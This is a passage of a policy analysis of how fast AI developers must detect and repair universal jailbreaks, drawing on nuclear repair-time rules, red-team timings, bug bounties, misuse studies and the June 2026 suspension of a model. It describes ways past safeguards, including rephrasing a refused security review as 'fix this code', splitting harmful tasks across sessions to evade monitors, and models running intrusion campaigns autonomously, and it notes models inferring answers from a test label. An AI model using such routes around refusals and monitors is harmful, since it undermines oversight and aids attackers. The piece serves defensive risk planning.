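Suppose first that the added risk climbs evenly from $20 million to $180 million over the six months after a failure. It rises by about $27 million a month and passes T after about 1.1 months, or 34 days. A developer with a 30-day window has less than four days to notice the failure if it is to correct it before then. If it takes a week to notice, the correction arrives on day 37, when the added risk is about $53 million, so the breach is small and lasts only a few days. If it takes a month, the added risk reaches about $73 million.

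The starting level of risk matters as much as how fast it rises. If the safeguarded model had added $40 million instead of $20 million, risk would have passed T after about 13 days, and a 30-day window would have failed even with instant detection. A developer that wants a month to fix a problem therefore needs to release the model with risk well below the threshold.

Now suppose that each failure immediately raises the added risk to $180 million, where it stays for a month until the developer corrects the deployment. The rate passes T on the first day, so no correction can keep it below T at every moment. The developer can at most keep the average over the year below T, which is a weaker standard than the one in the Clymer safety case.

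With two failures in a year, the added risk is $180 million for two months and $20 million for the other ten, an average of $46.7 million. With three failures, the average is $60 million. The developer corrects every failure within a month in both years, but the deployment meets the weaker standard only in the year with two failures.

A correction window therefore limits yearly risk only if something also limits the number of failures. In this example, the deployment can be without working safeguards for at most 68 days a year, including the days before the developer notices a failure.

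| Failures in a year | Longest average duration that keeps the yearly average below T |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68 days |
| 2 | 34 days |
| 3 | 22 days |
| 6 | 11 days |
| 12 | 5 days |

A developer can't promise how many jailbreaks other people will find. Judging by the number researchers have already found, failures may be common, although one repair might block many related jailbreaks. The developer could instead promise to limit the total time each year that jailbreaks stay unfixed. For example, it might allow itself 60 days a year with an unfixed universal jailbreak. After those days were used up, it would restrict access immediately whenever another appeared.

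### How nuclear regulators set repair times

American nuclear plants already work under time limits of this kind. A plant's technical specifications list equipment that has to be available while the reactor runs. If any of it fails, the operator must restore it within a fixed "completion time", also called an allowed outage time, or shut the reactor down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists 8, 12, 24 and 72 hours and 7 and 14 days among the usual limits.

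When a plant asks for a longer limit, NRC expects it to calculate how much one outage of that length would add to the probability of damage to the reactor core:

added probability = (yearly rate with the equipment out − normal yearly rate) × length of the outage in years

Suppose the normal rate is one in 100,000 a year and rises to one in 10,000 while a certain pump is out of service. If the regulator accepts an added probability of one in a million per outage, the plant can run without the pump for about four days. The next standard limit below that is 72 hours. These numbers are invented, but NRC does compare the added probability with acceptance guidelines, and it makes a separate comparison for the probability of a large early release of radioactive material.

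The same arithmetic works for a jailbreak. In the example of sudden failures, an open jailbreak adds expected damage at a rate of $160 million a year. If the developer will accept $5 million of expected damage from any one failure, the jailbreak can stay open for about 11 days.

NRC also addresses repeated and overlapping outages, which a limit on a single outage doesn't cover. Its yearly risk calculation accounts for how often outages happen. Longer limits make it more likely that two pieces of equipment will be out of service together. This has little effect on average risk, but the risk during the overlap can be large, so plants identify dangerous combinations in advance and may add backup equipment or extra tests during an outage. An AI developer could similarly rule out raising usage limits or relaxing a second classifier while a universal jailbreak remains unfixed.

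However, plants have much better data than AI developers. NRC considers these calculations fairly insensitive to uncertainty because a longer outage exposes a plant to more of a familiar risk, which engineers can estimate from operating experience. No comparable record exists of people misusing AI models to attempt large-scale harm. Even with their better data, NRC tells plants not to base a request on risk calculations alone.

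A plant can't change its own limits, but it can ask the regulator to extend them if repairs regularly take longer than they allow. NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021) announced a second revision of the guide, which still covers completion times. The regulator can also suspend an approval, as NRC did in November 2016 with an industry template for completion times derived from risk calculations. The industry group behind the template submitted a revised version after a series of public meetings.

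### Factories and cars

Engineers who design automatic safety systems begin with the time available before an accident. In factories and chemical plants, they call this the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, quoting an international standard, defines it as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety system did nothing. The car industry's fault tolerant time interval is the minimum time between a fault in a vehicle's electronics and a possible hazardous event. The vehicle must detect and react to the fault within that time. Texas Instruments, which makes chips for such systems, describes the two measures as similar. The timing condition for AI has the same form, with correction having to take less time than harm.

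These engineers usually add a margin. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) describes a common rule of thumb that a safety function should respond in less than half the process safety time. A safety function might be a sensor that detects high pressure and a valve that then closes. Both can slow down as dirt builds up, and the margin allows for this. The response time could grow by about 7% a year for ten years before using up the margin. Dearden calls the rule somewhat arbitrary and would rather estimate how quickly each part will slow down.

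The rule would give the developer in Clymer and colleagues' simulation a month and a half to detect and correct a failure, instead of three months. With a one-month correction window, the developer would have to notice the failure within about two weeks. An AI developer has reason to want a margin because its response could slow down, as a valve's does, and also because the time to threshold could shrink as models and the tools around them improve. A window that was short enough at release might be too long a year later, even if the developer responds as quickly as before.

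The car industry also has a method for measuring the available time. Engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a hazard score from 0 to 100, which a computer calculates from factors such as distance, speed, traffic and visibility. Engineers choose the score that counts as the start of the hazard, introduce a fault and measure how long the score takes to pass that level. The shortest time they find for each hazard becomes the limit.

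An AI developer could copy part of this by switching off the safeguards for a group of testers and timing how long they take to get the dangerous help. The test would have to stop before a biological attack, so experts would still have to estimate the rest of the timeline. The developer would also have to decide whether to plan for the shortest credible project, as Jones and colleagues do, or to average over all attackers, as Clymer and colleagues do. The average suits a threshold of expected harm, but if a few attackers are much faster than the rest, some harm will occur before a window based on the average closes.

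### How quickly people misuse models

The case for a one-month window is strongest for weapons projects that include slow physical work. An attacker who wants to make a pathogen has to obtain materials and equipment and get laboratory procedures to work, and better answers from a model can remove only some of the delay. But the timescale of months in the Clymer argument is assumed, not measured. The uplift model counts only projects that last more than two weeks, so the simulation can't reveal a threat that develops in three days. Experts have to rule out such threats before anyone runs the simulation.

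Cyberattacks involve far less physical work. An attacker who already has access to a network may be able to use a model's answer within minutes, and one who has the model operate his tools doesn't need to read the answer. A whole operation can still take much longer, because the attacker has to find a target, break in and locate what he wants.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the best recent evidence, by examining how attackers used models in 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compares each account's activity with a public catalogue of attack techniques. Most of the activity was preparation, with 69% of the users developing attack tools, mainly malware. Only 6.5% used the model for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. The developer has some time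 to react when someone asks for malware, because they still have to deploy it, but someone who asks for help inside a victim's network may already be doing damage.

Between the first and second halves of the year, malware and other tool development fell by 12%, while searches for accounts on compromised systems rose by 8.9% and automated theft of data rose by 6.2%. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of users as medium risk or higher in the first half and 56% in the second. They found that users with low and moderate skill were also starting to use models in live operations, so a developer can't assume that novices will be slow in this field.

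In an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, attackers connected the model to hacking tools and had it carry out much of the operation by itself. The model moved from reconnaissance to breaking in and stealing data, choosing its next steps as it went. The attackers compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users used at least as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the danger mainly to how the attackers linked the techniques together. That kind of automation removes the pauses in which a person would read the output and choose the next step.

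Guru and colleagues selected accounts that Anthropic had caught and had enough detail about, so their sample may not be typical of attackers. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk ratings. The ratings measure how worrying a user's activity was, and a user could get a high rating without attacking anyone. Most importantly for a correction window, Guru and colleagues did not report how long the operations took, so a developer couldn't use the study to choose between a two-day and a two-week window. The study does give good reason to expect the time between help and harm to shrink in cyberattacks.

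*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly describes attackers doing familiar things faster. It cites a count by the security company CrowdStrike in which attacks by adversaries using AI rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025. Most of the attacks used existing methods, and AI mainly added speed and volume. Both shorten the time to threshold, because speed brings the first damage forward and volume increases the number of attackers who can exploit a new jailbreak.

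### Harms that are too fast to correct

Clymer and colleagues concede that their safety case is hard to make when someone can cause significant harm with a few requests. They mostly consider projects in which an attacker works with the model for days or weeks. For much faster threats, they think the developer probably couldn't update its safeguards in time, and they leave the problem to future work.

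For such threats, the length of the window hardly affects the total risk. Suppose the safeguarded model adds $20 million of risk a year, and each failure causes another $15 million of expected damage, all within a few hours, before anyone can respond. Two failures a year bring the total to T, $50 million, and a third takes it over. Repairing every failure in a day instead of a week would not lower the total. The developer could stay below T only by having fewer failures or by reducing the damage from each one.

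Prevention can include stronger safeguards and decisions about who gets the model. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now blocks prohibited cyber activity on its most capable models as each request arrives, and sends riskier dual-use requests through a programme for verified security professionals. The company is also studying what its most capable model can do in cyberattacks before making it widely available. None of these measures requires the developer to act faster than an attacker who already has the help he needs.

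Society can also reduce the damage from a successful attack, for example by using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. Clymer and colleagues leave such measures out of their safety case, but show that the uplift model could represent them as a lower chance of success or less damage per success. In the worked example, defenders would have to reduce the damage from each successful attack by about 72% to bring the added risk of the unprotected model down to T. The deployment would then stay within its threshold even if the safeguards failed completely, however long the repair took.

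Quick correction is still useful when each attack is fast, because many attackers can use the same jailbreak. The developer can't prevent the first loss, and it can't rely on a promise of correction to show that the deployment stays below the risk threshold T. But it can prevent most of the losses that would follow.

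## Would the developer find out in time?

A correction window opens only once the developer knows that something is wrong. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a developer with a 30-day window has about 60 days to notice a universal jailbreak. The developer can search for flaws with its own red team, reward outsiders for reporting them, monitor traffic to the model, investigate suspicious accounts, and accept unsolicited reports. Red teams and reward programmes can reveal a flaw before anyone has used it to do harm, while monitoring and investigations usually reveal it only when a user is already trying to do so.

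### How long experts need

The best public figures on how fast a good red team works come from the British government's testers at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team and helped write the Clymer paper, gave times for this and other comparisons in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. For 2026, The Decoder reports how long the institute needed to jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Penligent describes the institute's results for GPT-5.6, citing the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model.

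| What the institute tested | Time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Earlier of two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes, with an attack already public |
| Later of the two | Over 7 hours |
| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other kinds of harm | About 10 minutes |
| Latest models from different developers | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours |
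| GPT-5.5, cyberattacks (2026) | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, cyberattacks (2026) | Within hours for some; at least one found in every round before launch |

Davies calls time a rough metric, and his team had help that outsiders don't usually get. When the team tested safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it unpublished prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. An attacker without that help would probably need longer.

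Still, a developer that hires testers this skilled can expect them to find some universal jailbreak within a day or so. Finding the one an attacker is using is harder. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks that the institute reported on GPT-5.6, and the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. If many flaws exist, a red team can report a new one every week and still miss the one an attacker is using.

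Automated tests are faster but narrower. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against new models, which quickly reveals whether an earlier weakness has returned. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A fixed set can't contain an attack nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a partial remedy used in another fixed test set, where half the prompts come from an attacking program that the company kept out of training.

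### A race with everyone else

A red team may learn of a flaw late even if its members are good. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose 50 red-teamers and 450 equally able outsiders search independently for the same flaw. Each of the 500 is equally likely to find it first, so the chance that a red-teamer does is one in ten.

Suppose also that one person working alone would need 5,000 days on average to find the flaw, and that the chance of success is the same every day. The 500 together would then find it after about 10 days on average, but the 50 red-teamers would need about 100. If the outsiders keep quiet, the developer learns of the flaw an average of 90 days after someone first finds it.

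A reward programme, often called a bug bounty, can change this by persuading people who were already searching to report what they find, and by bringing in new searchers. In the table, the bounty first persuades 150 of the 450 outsiders to report, then also attracts 300 newcomers who report everything they find.

| | People who would tell the developer | Everyone searching | Chance the developer hears first | Average delay after first discovery | Chance of a delay over 60 days |
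|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team only | 50 | 500 | 10% | 90 days | 49% |
| Bounty wins over 150 outsiders | 200 | 500 | 40% | 15 days | 5% |
| Bounty also attracts 300 newcomers | 500 | 800 | 63% | 4 days | 0.1% |

If the developer relied only on its red team, it would miss its 60-day allowance about half the time. Doubling the red team to 100 people would raise the team's chance of being first to only 18%, so a developer may gain more from giving outsiders a reason to report.

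In practice, the developer may find a jailbreak later or sooner than the model predicts. Fifty red-teamers who share an office and a set of methods may search only about as well as ten independent people, although their inside knowledge of the safeguards helps. If an outsider posts a jailbreak publicly, the developer finds out at once, provided that it monitors the website where the jailbreak appears. The long delays therefore apply mostly to jailbreaks that people keep secret or trade privately. Fewer attackers have those, but the ones who do may be more serious.

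Actual bounties are also narrower than the one in the table. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes OpenAI's programme for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5. The programme offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all five of its test questions without setting off moderation, and smaller awards for partial success. Applicants needed relevant experience, testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, and only jailbreaks of the model in OpenAI's desktop coding application counted. The programme therefore gave researchers no reason to report a jailbreak they found in August or in ordinary ChatGPT.

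The hypothetical developer in the Clymer paper also buys a jailbreak on the black market whenever the price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. Buying jailbreaks this way reaches sellers who would never apply to an official programme, but a developer known to pay could draw more sellers into the market.

### What FAR.AI's leaderboard measured

A developer can also learn of weaknesses in its safeguards from independent tests. In July 2026 FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models under the same conditions, and sent the companies a full version of its results before publishing. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the testers collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

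They tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first ran each attack on eight requests per domain and continued only with the attacks that succeeded at least half the time. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if, in the end, it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

| Model | Found at random (of 1,000) | Found with expert guidance (of 500) | Average cost per jailbreak, random search | Estimated cost to find and confirm one, by domain |
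|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; biology over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; biology over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 in every domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 in every domain |

The two cost columns measure different things. The average divides all the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found, including near-copies. The estimate by domain is for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure that it works reliably. This is why *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for Grok's cyber domain, while the estimate by domain is $206. The same announcement claims that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain, which goes further than the paper, which found no universal biological jailbreak for any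 of the four.

These prices apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. They do show that some flaws are very cheap to find. A developer could repeat the random search on its own model every week for less than it pays one engineer. If it learns of a $58 jailbreak from somebody else, it probably wasn't looking or had decided not to act.

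The developer would have to repeat the search for jailbreaks after every update. Under expert guidance, FAR.AI found ten universal biological jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better or did worse in the other four domains.

### What a null result shows

Finding nothing in 1,000 random attempts is evidence that working combinations are rare. By a standard statistical rule, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand combinations would pass their test. But the components can form more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which it considers powerful but often more complex and expensive.

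The automated graders also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology, when FAR.AI compared their results with human judgements on 600 responses. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67% and fail to qualify. The miss rate must be lower in some cases, since Grok 4.3 did produce biological jailbreaks that passed. Even so, the biology results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear from the $14,200 figure.

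FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who also helped write the leaderboard paper, describe one that works for cyberattacks. FAR.AI says that its result is "not a certificate of safety". Under a correction commitment, a null result can support the claim that common attacks aren't working today, but not that the correction period doesn't need to start.

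### What monitoring sees

OpenAI's misuse monitors check users' prompts and the model's answers in real time, send the riskier cyber content for deeper review, and block answers that break OpenAI's rules. A blocked answer alerts the developer within moments. However, a successful jailbreak may get past both the model's own refusals and the monitor, in which case the developer gets no alert. A developer that learns of jailbreaks mainly from its own classifiers is therefore least likely to learn of the jailbreaks that defeat those classifiers.

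Attackers can also split a harmful task into steps that are each permissible, and OpenAI acknowledges that a user can spread these steps across sessions, accounts and products. For accounts it considers higher risk, the company has expanded the context its monitors examine. A separate system checks whether the model itself exceeds its instructions, but some requests carry no lasting identifier, so the system can't connect them into one history. It may also intervene only after a harmful action. None of these tools covers an attacker who does part of the work on another company's model.

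Investigators can catch some of what automated monitoring misses by studying suspicious accounts over time. The most complete public report of what they find is Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's threat intelligence team together identified the accounts, and the researchers gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100.

The number of techniques a user tried correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27). The median user tried 16. The group behind the espionage campaign of November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 because of how it had automated its attack, and the public catalogue of attack techniques has no entry for that kind of automation. The best single marker of high risk was asking for help moving between machines inside a network. The 54 users who did so scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all users.

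An alarm that counts suspicious requests could therefore miss the worst attackers. Anthropic has changed its classifiers to look for the techniques that go with high scores, and is developing ways to detect attacks that a model runs on its own. But a study of banned accounts can't show what share of misuse the company detects, and this one doesn't report how long users were active before they were banned. A developer would need that figure to include a detection time in its safety case.

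Reports from outside can fill some of these gaps. Amazon's researchers found their Fable 5 jailbreak shortly after the model's launch, according to CybersecAsia. The British institute has a direct route to the companies, which try to fix what it finds and then report back, according to Davies in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Most outsiders have no such route, and the 60 days keep running while a report sits unread, just as they do while a flaw is undiscovered.

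### Disputes over the trigger

Even after a prompt report, people can still disagree about whether the correction window should open, because a developer can observe a jailbreak but can only estimate expected harm.

In the worked example, T is $50 million a year, and the deployment crosses it once more than 35% of novices get their 50 answers. Suppose a new jailbreak appears and the red team estimates that 40% of novices would now get them, which puts the added risk at $60 million. Managers object that the red-teamers are more skilled than real novices and order a second evaluation. It takes six weeks and gives 30%, or $40 million, so the 60-day window never starts. Either figure could be right. Clymer and colleagues call for cautious estimates, which favours the higher one, but the developer chooses which becomes official. If the second evaluation had confirmed the first, the developer would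 have already used 42 of its 60 days.

OpenAI's assessment of Astra shows how much room there can be for disagreement about whether a model has passed a threshold. Under the company's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra broke into a widely used browser and took control of a hardened operating system. In tests by Irregular, an outside laboratory, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI took the cautious reading and declared the threshold met. A company that wanted to avoid extra safeguards could have cited Irregular's results and waited for more evidence.

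A more sensitive trigger makes delay harder but raises more false alarms. Suppose an indicator gives a reading every week, and safeguards fail in two weeks of the year. A sensitive setting that detects 90% of failures and gives false alarms in 5% of the other 50 weeks would produce an average of 1.8 real alarms and 2.5 false ones a year. A less sensitive setting that detects 60% of failures and gives false alarms in 1% of the other weeks would average one false alarm every two years, but it would miss two in five failures. If every alarm meant restricting the model, the developer would have good reason to prefer the less sensitive setting.

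A commitment could avoid much of this conflict by attaching a smaller obligation to the first alarm. A sensitive indicator would start an investigation with its own short deadline. The full correction window would open automatically unless the developer showed that the alarm was false, so a slow second evaluation would no longer help the developer. OpenAI's half-hour rule for its own experiments already puts the burden of proof on the developer.

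### Indicators agreed in advance

The developer could also replace the estimate of harm with an indicator that outsiders can observe. The indicator has to measure how hard a jailbreak was to find or use. If the discovery of any universal jailbreak were enough to open the window, it would always be open, because the UK institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. A developer might instead agree to open the window if a skilled team can get past its biological safeguards in under three hours, or if someone publishes a jailbreak that works on 75% of a secret set of requests.

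Such rules are cruder than an uplift model. A team may get lucky, though using several teams would reduce the effect of luck. A jailbreak that works on 74% of requests is also hardly safer than one that works on 75%. The developer should derive the thresholds from its risk estimate before release, when it doesn't yet know which thresholds would favor it. It should avoid raw counts of banned accounts, because better monitoring raises the count even if misuse stays the same.

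Indicators can also become unreliable over time. After surveying 20 experts, OpenAI treated a score of 30% on a protein-binding test as a sign of dangerous biological ability. It retired the test in 2026, partly because some versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test software that each question had one right answer. OpenAI had good reasons for dropping the test and gained nothing by doing so, because Astra scored zero. But a commitment tied to that score would have been left without a trigger. A commitment therefore needs a rule that keeps the old indicator in force until a replacement is ready, preferably one that an outsider has approved.

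### Letting an outsider decide

The developer now usually makes the final judgement. OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards for Astra were sufficient after a recommendation from the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. An outside body with no stake in sales would have less reason to wait for a more convenient estimate. The UK institute's work with OpenAI shows that outsiders can get enough access to test safeguards properly, though OpenAI had agreed to provide it.

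An outsider has biases too. It may face blame if it misses a catastrophe but suffer no loss if customers lose a useful service, so it might declare too readily that risk has passed the threshold. It could also be slow, especially if it had to build its own estimate of expected harm for each report.

Giving the outside body a narrower job would reduce both problems. The agreed indicator would start the 30-day window automatically, and the outside body could cancel it only if the evidence showed a false alarm. The developer would have to supply that evidence while its engineers were already working on a repair. If the outside body took three weeks to decide, the developer would have nine days left, so it would have a strong reason to hand over its data on the first day.

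## Can the risk be brought down within the window?

A developer that learns of a dangerous jailbreak can repair its safeguards, usually by retraining its classifiers, or restrict the model. Clymer and colleagues expect their hypothetical developer to try a repair first, then restrict the model if an attack defeats every safeguard and nobody can find a defence.

### Repairing a classifier from a few examples

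Research on jailbreaks used to aim mainly for defences that would withstand any attack, but people publicly broke some of the best within hours of release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers accept some successful attacks and get good at blocking the next ones. Starting from one jailbreak that has worked, a language model writes up to 1,000 imitations that apply the same trick to other harmful requests, a step the paper calls proliferation. Engineers then retrain the classifier on the imitations and harmless requests, and set its cut-off so that it refuses about as often as before.

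The test used six kinds of jailbreak against three models. The defence was given one example of each kind and then tested on new attacks, some using the same trick and others a variant of it. For instance, the example might be a request written in a simple letter-shifting cipher, and a later attack might use Morse code.

Retraining the classifier worked best of the five methods tested. It cut the success rate of attacks using the original tricks by 99.6% and that of variants by 93.6%. About 12% of all the attacks still succeeded without the imitations, compared with about 1.3% with them. Another method, in which a language model writes text patterns for a filter to block, also did well against the original tricks but much worse against variants.

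The benchmark shows how few examples a developer needs to see before making a repair, but not how long the repair takes. Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens. They warn that attackers who know the method may design attacks to evade it.

### How long a repair takes

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which gives times for such corrections, covers the stricter protections introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. These protections at first guarded only against help with biological weapons. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise, retrained a classifier on imitations of the first half, and tested it on the second half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 190 tries per success,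 up from about nine, and each failure would give Anthropic another chance to ban the attacker.

| Step | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|
| Train a new classifier | 30 to 40 minutes |
| Evaluate it | 1 to 2 hours |
| Put it into service | Days in some cases |
| Whole repair, if adjusting the classifiers is enough | Often 1 to 10 days |
| Whole repair, if the attack reveals a fundamental weakness | Weeks to months |

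A 30-day window is ample for a ten-day repair but may be too short for one that requires a new kind of defence, and the developer can't know in advance which it will face. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published the same month, sets a looser target of reinforcing the classifiers "within days to weeks", depending on the threat. These are planning figures from the launch of the new protections, so they don't show how long repairs took once the public was using the model.

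Anthropic also expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. That is at most about 37 to 73 days a year. In the earlier example of sudden failures, average risk passes T if the deployment spends more than 68 days a year without working safeguards, so the top of Anthropic's range would be slightly too high. The comparison is rough, because the example uses invented numbers and Anthropic expects such jailbreaks to make the model's answers worse. But even if a developer finished every repair in ten days, well inside a 30-day window, seven repairs in a year would mean 70 days without working safeguards, enough to push average risk past T in the example.

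The safeguards report contains a 30-day limit. If Anthropic learned of a change that could materially weaken its safety argument, such as universal jailbreaks becoming easy to find, its Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and "take appropriate corrective action within 30 days". Clymer and colleagues proposed a similar window in the same month. However, Anthropic didn't specify how low the risk had to be on day 30, or what it would do if no repair was ready. It has also since replaced the version of its scaling policy under which it made the promise.

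### Whether a repair holds

The red-teamers in Anthropic's test wrote all 16,000 prompts before the new classifier existed, so none of the prompts was designed to beat it. Real attackers try again after a repair, and the testers whose attacks OpenAI blocked on GPT-5.6 expected to find similar attacks. A developer would learn more by giving the repaired system back to the person who found the jailbreak and paying for a second one.

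Repairs also tend to block more harmless requests. Anthropic's retrained classifier wrongly flagged 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. The company thinks it could reduce this by training on more examples of harmless advanced biology. Without such work, frequent repairs could make the system much less useful to users. If ten repairs each raised the rate by as much as this one, the classifier would block more than half the questions.

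Anthropic lists heavier classifiers among its possible responses to jailbreaks that resist patching. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use. The paper presents a more robust replacement that needs much less computing power, though it states that no defence is perfectly robust. Lower computing requirements make it easier for a developer to add a second layer of screening while it works on a lasting repair.

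### Daily patching and how to test it

The developer in the Clymer safety case retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours, without waiting for risk to approach the threshold. It trains them on newly discovered jailbreaks from its own monitoring, the internet and its reward programme. Anthropic's figures suggest that this schedule is ambitious, because deploying a classifier sometimes takes more than a day, although training and evaluating one fit easily within that time.

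Daily patching is also hard to test. A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak in the morning can get answers to every request in the test before the next patch arrives. Clymer and colleagues think a real novice would use only a few answers that day because he has to spend the rest of his time on other parts of the project. An ordinary red-team test would therefore make patching look almost useless.

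The paper's appendix proposes patching after 24 hours or after the red-teamer has obtained N answers, whichever comes first. N is the largest number of answers a novice could benefit from in a day, which is three in the paper's example. A red-teamer who wants 50 answers would therefore have to get past 16 patches. At Anthropic's speeds, training and evaluating 16 classifiers would take 24 to 43 hours, so the test is slow but feasible.

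If red-teamers rarely find a jailbreak, the test will involve little patching. The developer can then edit each jailbreak found into several variations and give each one to a different red-teamer. This produces several trials of how quickly patching stops an attack, so one lucky or unlucky red-teamer has less effect on the result.

Like the simulation, this test assumes that attackers can't save answers for later. If they can, patching after every third answer makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

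### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw a leading model within hours and took more than two weeks to bring it back. It had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The same day, it gave a few trusted organisations access for defensive cybersecurity to Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

Amazon researchers tested the models on code that contained known flaws and others they had planted. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by its founder Katie Moussouris, reports that Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code" instead. In several manual steps, the researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

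Amazon took its concerns to senior officials on Thursday 11 June. Accounts of the following day conflict. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, which draws on several American outlets, reports that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to remove the model voluntarily. But it also cites a source familiar with the company's position who said Anthropic suddenly got 90 minutes to remove the model and had heard nothing earlier of a threat to national security. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or take the model down. "Dario refused," he wrote, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

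The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) published a log of the cut-off in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. His script sent the model a greeting about once a minute, and the model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

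Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier. It reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reports that researchers from CAISI, the US testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure and CAISI's verdict come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. The figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported. In tests by Peng and colleagues, variants of a known attack were much harder to block than the original.

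The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

### Was the finding serious?

Anthropic and many security specialists thought it was not. Moussouris, who read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request, argues that the researchers had only made defensive requests, since programmers need to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). In Anthropic's own tests, eight other models produced the same exploit demonstration, which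 supports his view.

The government still had some reason for concern. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that even Moussouris found the technique easy, though she thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. An easy bypass is more worrying in a model built on the same system as Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities Fable 5's classifiers should block, but Amazon had obtained at least one demonstration of an exploit. Officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the technique, but their evidence is unclear and Anthropic disputed the claim.

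On balance, the finding looks minor. None of these accounts describes the technique enabling anything that weaker models couldn't do. Anthropic had already reached this view on 12 June, but officials would have had to trust a company with a product to protect. Amazon's interests are harder to judge, because it is both Anthropic's largest investor and a competitor.

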